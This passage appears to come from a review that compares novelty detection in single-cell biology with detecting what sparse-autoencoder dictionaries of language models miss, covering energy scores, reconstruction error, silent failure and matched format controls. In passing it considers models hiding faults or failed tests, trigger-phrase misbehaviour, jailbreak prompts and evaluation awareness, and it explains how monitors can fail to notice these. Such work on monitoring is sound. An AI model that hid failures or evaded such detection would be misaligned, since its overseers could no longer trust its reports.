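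López-De-Castro and colleagues print n as the denominator, but the standard formula, given by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, uses n + 1 because the new cell counts as one of the group. The numerator includes an extra 1 for the same reason. With n in the denominator, the least strange cell would have a p-value slightly above 1. The difference is harmless in practice, because it makes every p-value very slightly too large and the test therefore slightly more cautious.

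If a program flags every cell with a p-value of at most α, the chance of a false alarm on a known cell is at most α. This is because a new cell from the same population as the n calibration cells is equally likely to have any rank in strangeness among the n + 1 cells. With 999 calibration cells, the new cell has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among the ten strangest, which is what a p-value of 0.01 or less requires.

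The guarantee holds even if the autoencoder is poor. Random scores would also satisfy it, but they would flag new cells no more often than known ones.

It depends on exchangeability, meaning the calibration cells and the new known cell could swap places without changing the probability of the data. A batch effect or a disease can break this by making known cell types look unusual.

López-De-Castro and colleagues left naive B cells out of a reference of healthy immune cells, then tested whether a detector would flag them as new. It caught most of them in both healthy lung samples and samples from lung cancer patients. False alarms stayed within the guaranteed limit in the healthy samples but exceeded it in the cancer samples, where the disease had also changed the known cells, so the p-values there were no longer valid. A flagged cell could be a new type or a known type under new conditions,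 and telling them apart takes further evidence.

Even with exchangeable cells, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A formula from Bates and colleagues implies that with 999 calibration cells and a threshold of 1%, the actual false-alarm rate for a particular set typically falls between about 0.7% and 1.3%. They also describe adjusted p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but the adjustment lowers sensitivity. With 1,000 calibration cells, it raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

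### When new cells are rare

Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most flagged cells can be false alarms if the new type is rare. Suppose a query has 10,000 cells, of which 10 belong to a new type. This is realistic, since *Single-cell Transcriptomics in Autoimmune Diseases* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures to illustrate a population that makes up 0.1% of a sample. If the threshold allows a false-alarm rate of 1%, the program wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,990 known cells. It can correctly flag at most 10 new ones, so at least nine in ten of the flagged cells are false alarms.

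The naive B cells in the healthy lung samples were more common, at 1.54% of the query. If a detector caught all of them and its false-alarm rate equalled the threshold, about 39% of the cells it flagged would still be false alarms at a threshold of 1%, and about 76% at 5%.

Flagging can still be useful. In the example with 10 new cells, a detector that caught all 10 would flag about 110 of the 10,000 cells, and a biologist could check those for marker genes. The new cells might also cluster together, which would help distinguish them from false alarms scattered among several known types. Without this follow-up, a flagged cell is weak evidence of a new type.

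Statisticians often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the share of false alarms among flagged cells. For m cells, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k cells with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the expected share of false alarms to at most α.

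However, the procedure may then find nothing. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, point out that a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so the procedure can flag k cells only if

1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m

With 999 calibration cells, 10,000 query cells and α = 0.1, k has to be at least 100, so ten new cells can't meet this condition by themselves, however strange they look. For ten to be enough, the laboratory would need at least 9,999 calibration cells, and all ten new cells would have to look stranger than every calibration cell.

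The cutoff can be abrupt. Hennhöfer and Preisach give an example with 1,000 calibration points, 1,000 test points and α = 0.1. A detector that separates anomalies perfectly finds all the anomalies if there are ten, but only about 3% on average if there are five. Collecting more calibration data can help in the second case, but improving the detector can't.

### Hidden types and real differences

Most of the tests described so far come from teams evaluating their own methods. *Evaluation of out-of-distribution detection methods for data shifts in single-cell transcriptomics* (Theunissen, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) instead compares six existing methods, all from image-recognition research. The tests used three collections of cells and included new cell types that appeared naturally when the tissue or disease changed.

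They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen cell of a new type as more unusual than a randomly chosen cell of a known type. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Training cells | New cells | Number of new types | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | Bone marrow | 6 | 91.5% |
| Lung transplant tissue | Lung biopsy | 3 | About 96% |
| Healthy lung | Lungs with pulmonary fibrosis | 19 | 75.6% |
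| Healthy lung | Lungs with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 8 | 70.5% |

The energy score did best overall. It uses the raw numbers that a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. Raw numbers of 2 and 1 for two cell types give the same probabilities as 12 and 11, although a cell that resembles neither type may get the lower pair. The energy score preserves this difference, and it works with an existing classifier without retraining.

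Detection was clearly worse for the diseased lungs. The team thinks the disease itself or the larger number of patients is a more likely cause than integration, the step that removes differences between datasets. They had suspected integration because the lung disease data appeared to have gone through it already, but when they integrated the other two collections, detection of new types did not get worse.

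Theunissen and colleagues also ran an artificial test on the healthy lungs by leaving the rarest cell types out of training. The best AUROC was between 80% and 87%, higher than for either disease, and a different method scored highest. They conclude that results on artificial tests don't represent performance on real biological differences. The same concern would apply to testing an SAE by removing one concept from its training text.

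Even a high AUROC is a poor guide to how well a detector finds rare cells. Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 cells are new, and that one detector ranks each of them above 95% of the known cells. Its AUROC is 95%, but it can't flag any of the ten without also flagging about 500 known cells. A second detector ranks five of the new cells above every known cell and the other five above 90% of them. Its AUROC is also 95%, yet it can flag five new cells with no false alarms. In simulations by Hennhöfer and Preisach, detectors with equal AUROC likewise differed by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they found.

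## Detecting what a feature dictionary lacks

When an input doesn't fit an SAE's dictionary, reconstruction error can rise because the existing latents can't rebuild the activation, or more latents than usual can turn on. Researchers have used both signals to detect unfamiliar text, with good results when the text is very unusual. The signals are less dependable for a new behaviour that resembles familiar ones, because the SAE can sometimes rebuild the activations from a few existing latents with little error.

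A top-k SAE uses the same number of latents for every token, so its L0 can't rise on a single token. But over a passage of 100 tokens, an SAE with a k of 50 could use anywhere from 50 to 5,000 different latents, so that count could still rise.

### The energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combined the two signals into one number, which they call the energy score:

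F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the SAE's training data, so it is about 1 for a typical activation.

The rest of the score is a rarity term, which sums contributions from the active latents. Each latent contributes in proportion to its strength zᵢ and its rarity, which is based on pᵢ, the share of training examples on which it fired. At a strength of 1, a latent that fired on half of the examples adds nothing, one that fired on a tenth adds 2.2, and one that fired on one in 1,000 adds 6.9. An activation with twice the median error and the last two latents active at that strength would score 2 + 2.2 + 6.9 = 11.1.

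Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs with a sparsity penalty because they needed the number of active latents to be free to vary. The rarity term could still rise in a top-k SAE, though, if rare latents replaced common ones.

To test the score, they needed text that a language model had never seen, which is hard to find for a model trained on much of the internet. They therefore trained a small 25-million-parameter model on 650 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how it split a word into tokens. They trained SAEs on the model's activations for the same stories, then put typos into new stories, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters.

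When every word had a typo, the SAE at layer 6 used nearly 30% more distinct latents per story than it did on the clean version. The increase was nearly proportional to the share of misspelled words. Because this count covers a whole story, it can't show whether more latents were active on each token or whether the tokens had fewer latents in common.

The mean energy score rose for other unfamiliar text as well:

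| Text given to the small model | Mean energy score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

The score can't distinguish bad spelling from Elizabethan English, so a person who gets a high score still has to find out why.

If the team applied the formula exactly as written, the error term is about 1 on typical text, and nearly all of the 527.9 must come from the rarity term. The score would then mostly measure unusual latents, although the team designed the two terms to have similar sizes.

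Suresh and colleagues compared the energy score with two measures that don't need an SAE. One is the entropy of the model's predictions. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average while allowing for the directions in which activations normally vary. The figures below are AUROC, for which random guessing gives 50%:

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
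|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.2% | 98.2% |
| Entropy | 57.3% | 78.4% |

The energy score did best, but the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no dictionary, came close. A more distinctive advantage of the SAE-based scores is that they were nearly identical across SAEs trained from different random seeds, even though individual latents vary a lot.

The team then used Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta, with an SAE of 65,536 latents trained by Goodfire. Typos in 80% of the words raised the mean score for the children's stories from 771.8 to 858.9. The scores for clean and misspelled stories overlapped more than they had with the small model, probably because Llama's training data contained many typos.

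They also gave Llama about 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Successful prompts tended to activate more latents than failed ones, but a detector based on this difference sorted them correctly only 67.8% of the time. Since both groups were attacks, the result doesn't show how well such a detector would separate attacks from ordinary requests.

### Strange to the model or strange to the SAE

A high energy score could mean that a text is unlike the language model's training data, the SAE's training data, or both. The small-model experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the model and its SAEs were trained on the same stories. Llama was trained on an enormous range of text, while its SAE was trained only on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of chatbot conversations that Kissane and colleagues also used. A legal contract might therefore get a high score even though Llama's training data included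 many contracts.

In the refusal experiment, the SAE trained on web text left more of the variance in chat data unexplained than the one trained on chat, so the training text alone can affect how much variance an SAE explains.

Typos do seem to impair Llama itself. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. We can't tell from this how much of the rise in the energy score comes from the model and how much from the SAE. One could find out by training two SAEs on Llama, one with clean text and one with misspelled text. If only the SAE trained on clean text gave high scores to misspelled text, the rise would come mainly from the SAE.

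To find gaps in a dictionary, it is more useful to measure how unusual an input is relative to the SAE's training text than relative to the model's. During its own training, a model might have learned to hide faults, a behaviour that is absent from the SAE's text. But many harmless topics and layouts may also be absent from that text, and they will cause most of the alarms if they are much more common than the behaviour.

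### Comparing patterns of latents

Another way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to look at which latents are active, ignoring the reconstruction error. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their method resembles the prototypes that scPoli uses for cells:

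1. Train a top-k SAE on each of several layers of the classifier.
2. For each class, average the latent strengths over its training images.
3. For a new image, take the class that the classifier predicts and compute the cosine similarity between the image's latent strengths and that class's average.
4. Average the similarity over the layers, and flag the image if the result is below a threshold.

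They tested this on eight collections of images from outside the ImageNet classes. The table gives some results for a vision transformer, the stronger case. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that the method misclassifies as familiar when the threshold is set to classify 95% of familiar images correctly.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard, objects similar to those in ImageNet | 72.6% | 83.8% |
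| NINCO, also similar to ImageNet | 87.3% | 47.8% |
| iNaturalist, nature photographs | 96.4% | 15.2% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 98.6% | 3.5% |
| Average over all eight collections | 92.4% | 26.4% |

As with cells, new things are much harder to detect when they resemble known ones. The method flags as new almost all handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet, but it accepts as known more than four in five of the images in SSB-Hard, whose categories resemble ImageNet's.

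Karmacharya and colleagues compared their method with seven existing ones. Among the seven, the Mahalanobis distance had the best average AUROC, 89.4%, and the lowest average share of wrongly accepted images was 33.9%. On the other classifier, ResNet-50, their method had almost no advantage, averaging an AUROC of 89.6% against 89.3% for the best alternative. The classifier-based energy score (unrelated to the SAE energy score) did best in Theunissen and colleagues' tests on cells, but it averaged only 70.8% on the vision transformer. Evidently, a method's ranking in one field is a poor guide to its ranking in another.

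The experiment also supports the suspicion that labels mislead on unfamiliar inputs. Another AI model checked whether the labels of the most active latents fit each image, and it rated the labels as fitting more often for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

It isn't obvious how to use this method on a language model, because ordinary text has no agreed list of behaviours to average over in the way that an image classifier has a list of classes. The SAEs were also far denser than those for Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 384 of their 2,048 latents active at once. Karmacharya and colleagues tested only images, which they name as their main limitation.

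### What the reconstruction error contains

SAEs leave a substantial error even on ordinary text, so a missing feature has to stand out against it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this everyday error by testing how much of it a linear map could predict from the activation. They divided it as follows:

x − x̂ = Bx + r(x)

B is the matrix that best predicts the error from x. Bx is the linear part of the error, and the remainder, r(x), is the nonlinear part.

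Missing features should appear mainly in the linear part of the error. Suppose activations have two entries, (a, b), and the dictionary has only the direction (1, 0), whose strength the encoder measures perfectly. The error is then (0, b). A matrix can predict it exactly from the activations by dropping the first entry and keeping the second. An encoder's mistakes, such as leaving a latent off because its value falls just below a threshold, don't follow such a simple rule.

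Engels and colleagues fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. They checked that this wasn't merely because SAEs tend to produce reconstructions that are too short. If it were, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

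They also measured how the error changes with the size of the dictionary. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, for SAEs with about 60 active latents, the unexplained share of the variance closely followed

0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of latents. The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122 whatever the size. These two fits give the following breakdown:

| Latents | Total unexplained | Shrinks as the dictionary grows | Linear, but remains | Nonlinear |
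|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited, if the trends continue | 18.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part of the error to features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. If they are right, missing features account for about 40% of the error in the smaller dictionary and 15% in the larger one. A high error is therefore weaker evidence of a missing feature when the dictionary is large.

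Those causes remain uncertain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats the origin of the error that remains at any dictionary size as unresolved. Engels and colleagues found that allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear part of the error, while a better encoder barely did. The nonlinear part isn't harmless noise, since leaving it out worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. It stayed constant as dictionaries grew at middle layers, but fell somewhat at other layers.

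A comparison on medical text supports the link between linear error and missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma 2 9B SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones from Gemma Scope. On clinical text, the general-purpose SAEs left a larger error, and a linear map could predict more of it. We would expect both results if the general-purpose SAEs lacked latents for clinical concepts that the model represents.

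A safety team could use the same test on a whole domain, but could hardly use it on a rare behaviour, because B has far too many entries to fit from a few examples. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 entries, so B has about 12.8 million. The error vector may still carry information about a missing feature, so some researchers train classifiers on it directly.

Error also varies from token to token for ordinary reasons. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly, and for most SAEs a linear probe on the activation can predict 70–95% of the variance in the size of the error. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. A detector with a single threshold would therefore tend to flag difficult tokens, and it would be better to compare each error with the error expected for a similar activation.

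A dictionary's ordinary reconstruction error can easily hide a missing feature. Suppose activations have a squared length of 100, and the squared error is normally distributed with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 5. A new feature adds 9 to the squared length, and existing latents reproduce 60% of that, so the mean error rises by 3.6 to 25.6. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary tokens would be about 33.6, and only about 5% of tokens with the new feature would exceed it.

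With 100 independent examples of the behaviour, the same gap would be obvious, because their average error would be more than seven standard errors above normal. But someone would first have to know which examples to average.

### Silent failure

The worst case is a silent failure, in which the SAE reconstructs a new behaviour from familiar latents with low error and an ordinary L0. One small example was the planted fault that the "code" and "mistake" latents reproduced exactly. Someone reading the labels would see a plausible description of something else, much as annotation programs labelled the T cells missing from the lung atlas as ordinary T cells.

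The familiar latents don't have to resemble the new feature. Delisle and Tan prove that a top-k SAE can rebuild a direction perfectly from latents that are almost at right angles to it. For example, suppose the model's feature has direction (1, 0, 0), and the dictionary has two latents with directions of about (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, −0.995, 0). At a strength of 5 each, they add up to (1, 0, 0) because their second entries cancel. The error is zero and L0 is only 2, but each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the feature.

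The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, but not how often training produces them. A sparsity penalty would discourage this description, because its strengths total 10 for an activation of length 1. The energy score would also rise if the two latents were rare, so the rarity term could reveal some failures that the error alone would not. The rarity term wouldn't help detect a new behaviour that the SAE can describe using common latents at normal strengths.

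*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) finds that ordinary autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies well, both between groups of normal data and far outside the normal range, so that even obvious anomalies go undetected. Something similar could happen in an SAE if a familiar feature appeared at 20 times its usual strength. The feature's activation and the reconstruction would grow together, so the error could stay small. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, also warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

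### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have measured how often SAEs on language models fail silently. The closest experiment, in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used images. The researchers trained SAEs on an image model's activations for nine of the ten classes in Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, leaving out tench, a fish. They then looked for a latent, or a combination of latents, that was active on the tench images and on few others.

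Each candidate's score was its F1, which is 1 only if the candidate picks out every tench image and nothing else. In top-k SAEs, one latent reached 0.98 when the training data included tench, and the best combination of latents reached 0.80 when it didn't. For ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74 without tench in the training data. Of the images picked out by the ReLU combination that scored 0.74, 94% were tench, but it found only 61% of the tench images.

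Latents for other things can therefore identify much of an unseen class, as the experiments on cells suggested. Leaving out tench changed the error in identifying the other nine classes by only about 0.01 in either direction, so testing the dictionary on familiar concepts would not reveal that anything was missing.

The researchers needed labelled tench images to choose the right combination, which someone looking for an unknown behaviour wouldn't have. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the rest. Zhang and colleagues measured identification rather than reconstruction error, so we can't tell from their results whether an alarm based on error would have gone off.

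Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, measured reconstruction on unfamiliar images. They trained ReLU, top-k and gated SAEs on ImageNet and tested them on datasets including SSB-Hard and NINCO. Top-k SAEs reconstructed the unfamiliar images well. This helps when applying an SAE to new data, but it makes reconstruction error a weaker sign that the data are new.

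Comparisons of small and large dictionaries give some indirect evidence about language models. In the experiment by Bussmann and Leask, nearly all the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error, so their absence had contributed to that error. But *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* also reports latents in larger dictionaries that each closely resemble several latents in a smaller one and seem to be combinations of them. The smaller SAE can presumably reconstruct these concepts fairly well without a dedicated latent. Silent failure is most likely for such concepts, which the definition of a novel latent excludes.

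Researchers could measure silent failure by running the language-model version of the alpha-cell test on many concepts, with a separate SAE for each. They could set a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary passages, then record how often it flags passages about the missing concept. If it flags only about 1% of those, the failure is silent. The share of concepts for which this happens would be the rate of silent failure for that kind of SAE and concept.

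Deleting latents from a finished dictionary would take much less compute than training a new SAE for every concept, but it would probably make silent failure look rarer than it is. The remaining latents learned their directions while the deleted one was helping to reconstruct the activations. In an SAE trained without it, they might have shifted to cover the gap, leaving a smaller reconstruction error.

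## Telling a new state from a change in measurement

A high unfamiliarity score can come from a new cell state or behaviour, or from a different laboratory or text format. Biologists separate these possibilities with a matched control, a sample that differs from the sample of interest only in the condition studied. The same approach should work for an SAE if suitable comparison text exists.

### Correcting too little or too much

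Suppose a gene's average activity is 10 in an atlas of healthy people and 15 in patients from one hospital. The hospital's equipment adds 3 to every measurement and the disease adds 2, but the analyst sees only the total difference of 5. If the analyst corrects nothing, all of it looks like disease, which is under-correction. If the analyst shifts the patients' measurements until their average matches the atlas, this removes the disease's effect along with the equipment's, which is over-correction.

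No correction can separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of the disease using only the patients' data, because those data contain only the sum of the two. Measuring healthy people at the same hospital would make it possible to separate them. If the healthy people's average were 13, the equipment would account for 3 and the disease for 2.

### Which healthy cells to use

Dann, Cujba and colleagues (2023), in *Precise identification of cell states altered in disease using healthy single-cell references*, tested whether a large atlas can replace matched controls. An analysis uses healthy cells twice, first to build the space and then as the comparison for the patients' cells. This gives three designs:

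| Design | Builds the space | Compared with the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas only | Atlas | Atlas |
| Control only | Matched control | Matched control |
| Combined | Atlas | Matched control |

The team simulated a disease so that the right answer would be known, using blood cells from 1,248 healthy donors in 13 studies. They randomly split the 29 donors from one study into a "pseudo-disease" group of 16 and a control group of 13. The other 1,219 donors formed the atlas. They then deleted one cell type from the atlas and the control group, leaving it only in the pseudo-disease group, and did this for 15 cell types in turn. Since every donor was healthy, the deleted type was the only difference a good method should find.

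They used scArches to place the cells in the space, then grouped them into small, overlapping neighbourhoods of similar cells. For each neighbourhood, they counted the cells from each sample and tested whether the pseudo-disease group contributed more than the comparison group. They corrected for the large number of neighbourhoods tested, aiming for at most 10% false discoveries.

The atlas-only design produced many false positives, even in neighbourhoods with few or no cells of the deleted type. The combined design detected the deleted types with far fewer false positives. The control-only design did about as well when the team trained the model on the control and pseudo-disease cells together, but it produced more false positives when they trained the model on the control cells alone and then mapped the pseudo-disease cells onto the resulting space. All the designs integrated the data about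 equally well, so the atlas-only design probably failed because of the cells it used for comparison.

Joint training benefited from how the genes were selected. The model used the 5,000 most variable genes, and including the pseudo-disease cells in the selection made it more likely that marker genes for the deleted type would be among them. When the team selected the genes without those cells, the joint version did substantially worse.

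In a harder simulation with two altered cell types, the team deleted all classical monocytes and one of two subgroups of a second type from the references. The combined design did best overall, but its performance on CD4+ central memory T cells dropped significantly when the references lacked only a subgroup instead of the whole type. This is a guess, but the mapping may have over-corrected by moving the missing subgroup onto its close relatives.

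The method also needed many cells of a type to detect it. In the simulation, no design could detect the seven of the 15 types that had fewer than 250 cells. In a pseudo-disease group of about 7,500 cells, 250 is more than 3%, so a matched control doesn't make a rare state easy to find.

An atlas can make up for having few controls. All the designs became less sensitive when the control group was very small, but the combined design remained the best. It was also fairly stable with smaller atlases, as long as they had at least 10,000 cells.

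The team then applied the combined design to blood from 90 COVID-19 patients and 23 healthy volunteers. Infection activates interferon genes, which help defend the body against viruses, so these genes should tend to be more active in neighbourhoods with more patient cells. The correlation was 0.63 with the combined design and 0.52 with the control-only design.

The combined design also separated two altered forms of monocyte. The form with high interferon activity was most prominent in patients with mild or no symptoms, while the form with low interferon activity predominated in moderate to critical cases. With the control-only design, many monocytes from healthy people fell into the low-activity group, so that design failed to separate normal cells from altered ones.

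In a study of lung fibrosis, the control-only design gave high priority to some macrophage neighbourhoods that contained cells from unusually few samples. Dann and colleagues suspect that leftover batch effects were the cause. Checking how many people contributed cells to a finding is therefore a simple way to catch some false alarms.

These results support using a matched control, but all the simulations split the same study. Some of the researchers had developed the neighbourhood test, although two alternative tests gave similar results. The simulations also assume that the atlas contains every cell state found in the control and that the disease alters only some cell types. They measure false alarms and missed types but don't directly measure how much of a disease's effect the mapping removes, so they are better evidence about under-correction than over-correction.

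### The same design for a feature dictionary

With an SAE, the test uses the dictionary's feature space to compare passages that show the target behaviour with passages matched in format, language, length and topic. Comparing the target passages with the SAE's general training text instead would be like the atlas-only design, and just as prone to false alarms. For example, the typos raised the energy score even though they changed only the spelling of the stories.

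Here is an invented example of how to separate the effects of format and behaviour. The numbers are the average count of different latents active in a passage:

| | Without the behaviour | With the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 60 | 63 |
| Chat format | 72 | 75 |

Chat passages with the behaviour activate 15 more latents than plain prose without it. Chat passages without the behaviour activate 12 more than the same prose, so only 3 of the 15 are due to the behaviour. Without this control, a researcher might attribute all 15 to the behaviour.

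The top-right cell shows whether the behaviour's effect depends on format. Here the behaviour adds 3 latents in both formats. If plain prose with the behaviour had activated 70 latents, the behaviour would add 10 in prose but only 3 in chat, and it would be wrong to subtract a single format effect.

A small difference in the number of active latents can also hide a large change in which latents are active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that adding an adjective to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically switched off 20–60% of the latents that had been active on the noun alone, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In the invented example, the behaviour might have switched on 20 latents and switched off 17, leaving a net change of 3.

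Researchers should therefore compare each latent separately. For latent j, the behaviour's effect in chat format is

effect of behaviour = average zⱼ (chat, with behaviour) − average zⱼ (chat, without behaviour)

Average strengths are better than a record of on or off for telling a new state from a change in measurement. Bolik and colleagues found that, among lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% had readings close to zero on the noun and few had strongly negative ones. A small change in the activation may be enough to turn such latents on or off.

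If each of 65,536 latents is tested at a 1% false-alarm rate, about 655 would seem to respond to the behaviour by chance, so the analysis needs a correction for multiple tests like the one Dann and colleagues used. It should also treat passages, rather than tokens, as the independent examples, because tokens from the same passage share a topic and a writer, much as cells from one donor share that donor's traits.

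Matched text could also improve the conformal p-values that López-De-Castro and colleagues used for cells. If the calibration passages have the same format as the new ones, an unusual format alone is less likely to cause a low p-value.

Measurement effects are easier to check for in language models than in cells. Sequencing destroys a cell, so nobody can measure the same cell in two laboratories, but researchers can run a model on the same request in several formats and compare each version with its own control.

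### How much format changes the readings

The best example of a two-by-two comparison on a language model is in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), which examined claims that probes can detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained a probe this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after matching the two sets of prompts for length. Devbunova then had another model rewrite the ordinary requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options.

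The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding mainly to the layout. When Devbunova trained a new probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This may overstate the improvement, because all the ordinary requests came from one collection, which the new probe could partly have learned to recognise.

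Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same prompts to examine SAE latents in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. The average strengths of three latents were:

| Prompts | Latent 547 | Latent 134 | Latent 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, test | 1.6 | 34.9 | 12.3 |
| Benchmark format, ordinary request | 2.7 | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| Casual format, test | 44.6 | 49.3 | 0.04 |
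| Casual format, ordinary request | 13.8 | 44.1 | 1.0 |

When Nayan and colleagues pooled the formats, latent 547 averaged 23.1 on tests and 15.9 on ordinary requests, so it appeared to respond to being tested. The table shows that it responds mainly to casual format. It fires more on casual tests than on casual requests, but rewriting those requests in a formal tone raised its average on them from 13.8 to 46.6, slightly above its average on casual tests. Latent 15800 responds to tests only when they are in benchmark format, and pooling would hide this too. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory, and it covers one small model.

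Latents for reasoning have a similar problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 latents that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from general web text, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The two kinds of text differ in far more than reasoning. When they inserted a few words associated with each latent into the web text, 45–90% of the latents became more active, including those with small increases. In the main results, which cover three models, 23–66% showed a large increase.

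The team then tested 248 latents that had not responded to inserted words. For each latent, another AI model searched for ordinary text that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate it. None of the 248 met the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. The test was hard to pass because the AI model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples.

Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity makes SAEs favour such cues. Suppose a recurring word contributes 1 to an activation along a single direction, while the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 mutually perpendicular directions, which also gives a total length of 1. If the sparsity penalty lowers every strength by 0.15 and sets anything below zero to zero, the word keeps a strength of 0.85 and the reasoning's strengths all become zero. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also argues that SAEs which reconstruct one token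 at a time favour surface features. A behaviour that is harder to isolate than its format would be at the same disadvantage.

Language also affects the readings when the content stays the same. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, translated phrases that strongly activated latents in Gemma-2-2B. The latents' average activation was up to 26% lower in languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Malayalam, than in languages such as Spanish and Chinese. Machine translation errors may explain some of the gap. Using translations of the same sentences, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports latents that respond mainly to one language. Nobody seems to have made an equally direct comparison for encodings such as Base64, which can disguise a request as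 a string of letters and numbers.

The evidence for chat templates is less direct. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on complete conversations, each in the model's own chat template, instead of joining texts and cutting them into blocks of equal length, as is usual. On a logarithmic scale, the reconstruction error was 0.65 with the new method and 5.20 with a conventional one. Keeping each conversation separate may account for some of this improvement, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the template.

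When an SAE is applied to chats, the model may have changed as well as the format. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained its SAE on activations from GPT-4o's base model as it processed ordinary documents, then applied it to chats with later versions of the model. An unusual reading could therefore come from the chat format, the later training or the behaviour itself.

Passage length matters because it changes which token positions a comparison includes. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that some latents that fire on many tokens track position in the text. The first token can be especially problematic. Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, but only 3% after they excluded the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction still accounted for 99.7%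 after that exclusion. Leaving out the first token is not always enough, so a comparison should use the same positions in both sets of passages.

### When no matched control exists

Some behaviours may occur in only one format. For example, a model might hide a failed test midway through a long coding task, in a transcript full of commands and program output. Similar tasks in which the model reports the failure would make a good control. But the behaviour may have no plain-prose version, so researchers couldn't tell whether the same latents would respond to it in another format.

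The effects of format and behaviour are harder to separate if the format never occurs without the behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. Researchers would have only the 60 and the 75 from the invented example, and could not tell how much of the difference of 15 came from the phrase and how much from the misbehaviour. They could try a similar but harmless phrase, or use the model from before fine-tuning if it learned the behaviour then, but neither would be an exact match.

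Biologists often lack matched controls too. *Data standards for single‐cell RNA‐sequencing of paediatric cancer* (Xu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 datasets and found a general lack of matched healthy donors. The Human Cell Atlas is a poor substitute because, in late 2024, only 2.6% of its samples came from children. Even a suitable atlas would only partly solve the problem, because differences in donors and methods would remain.

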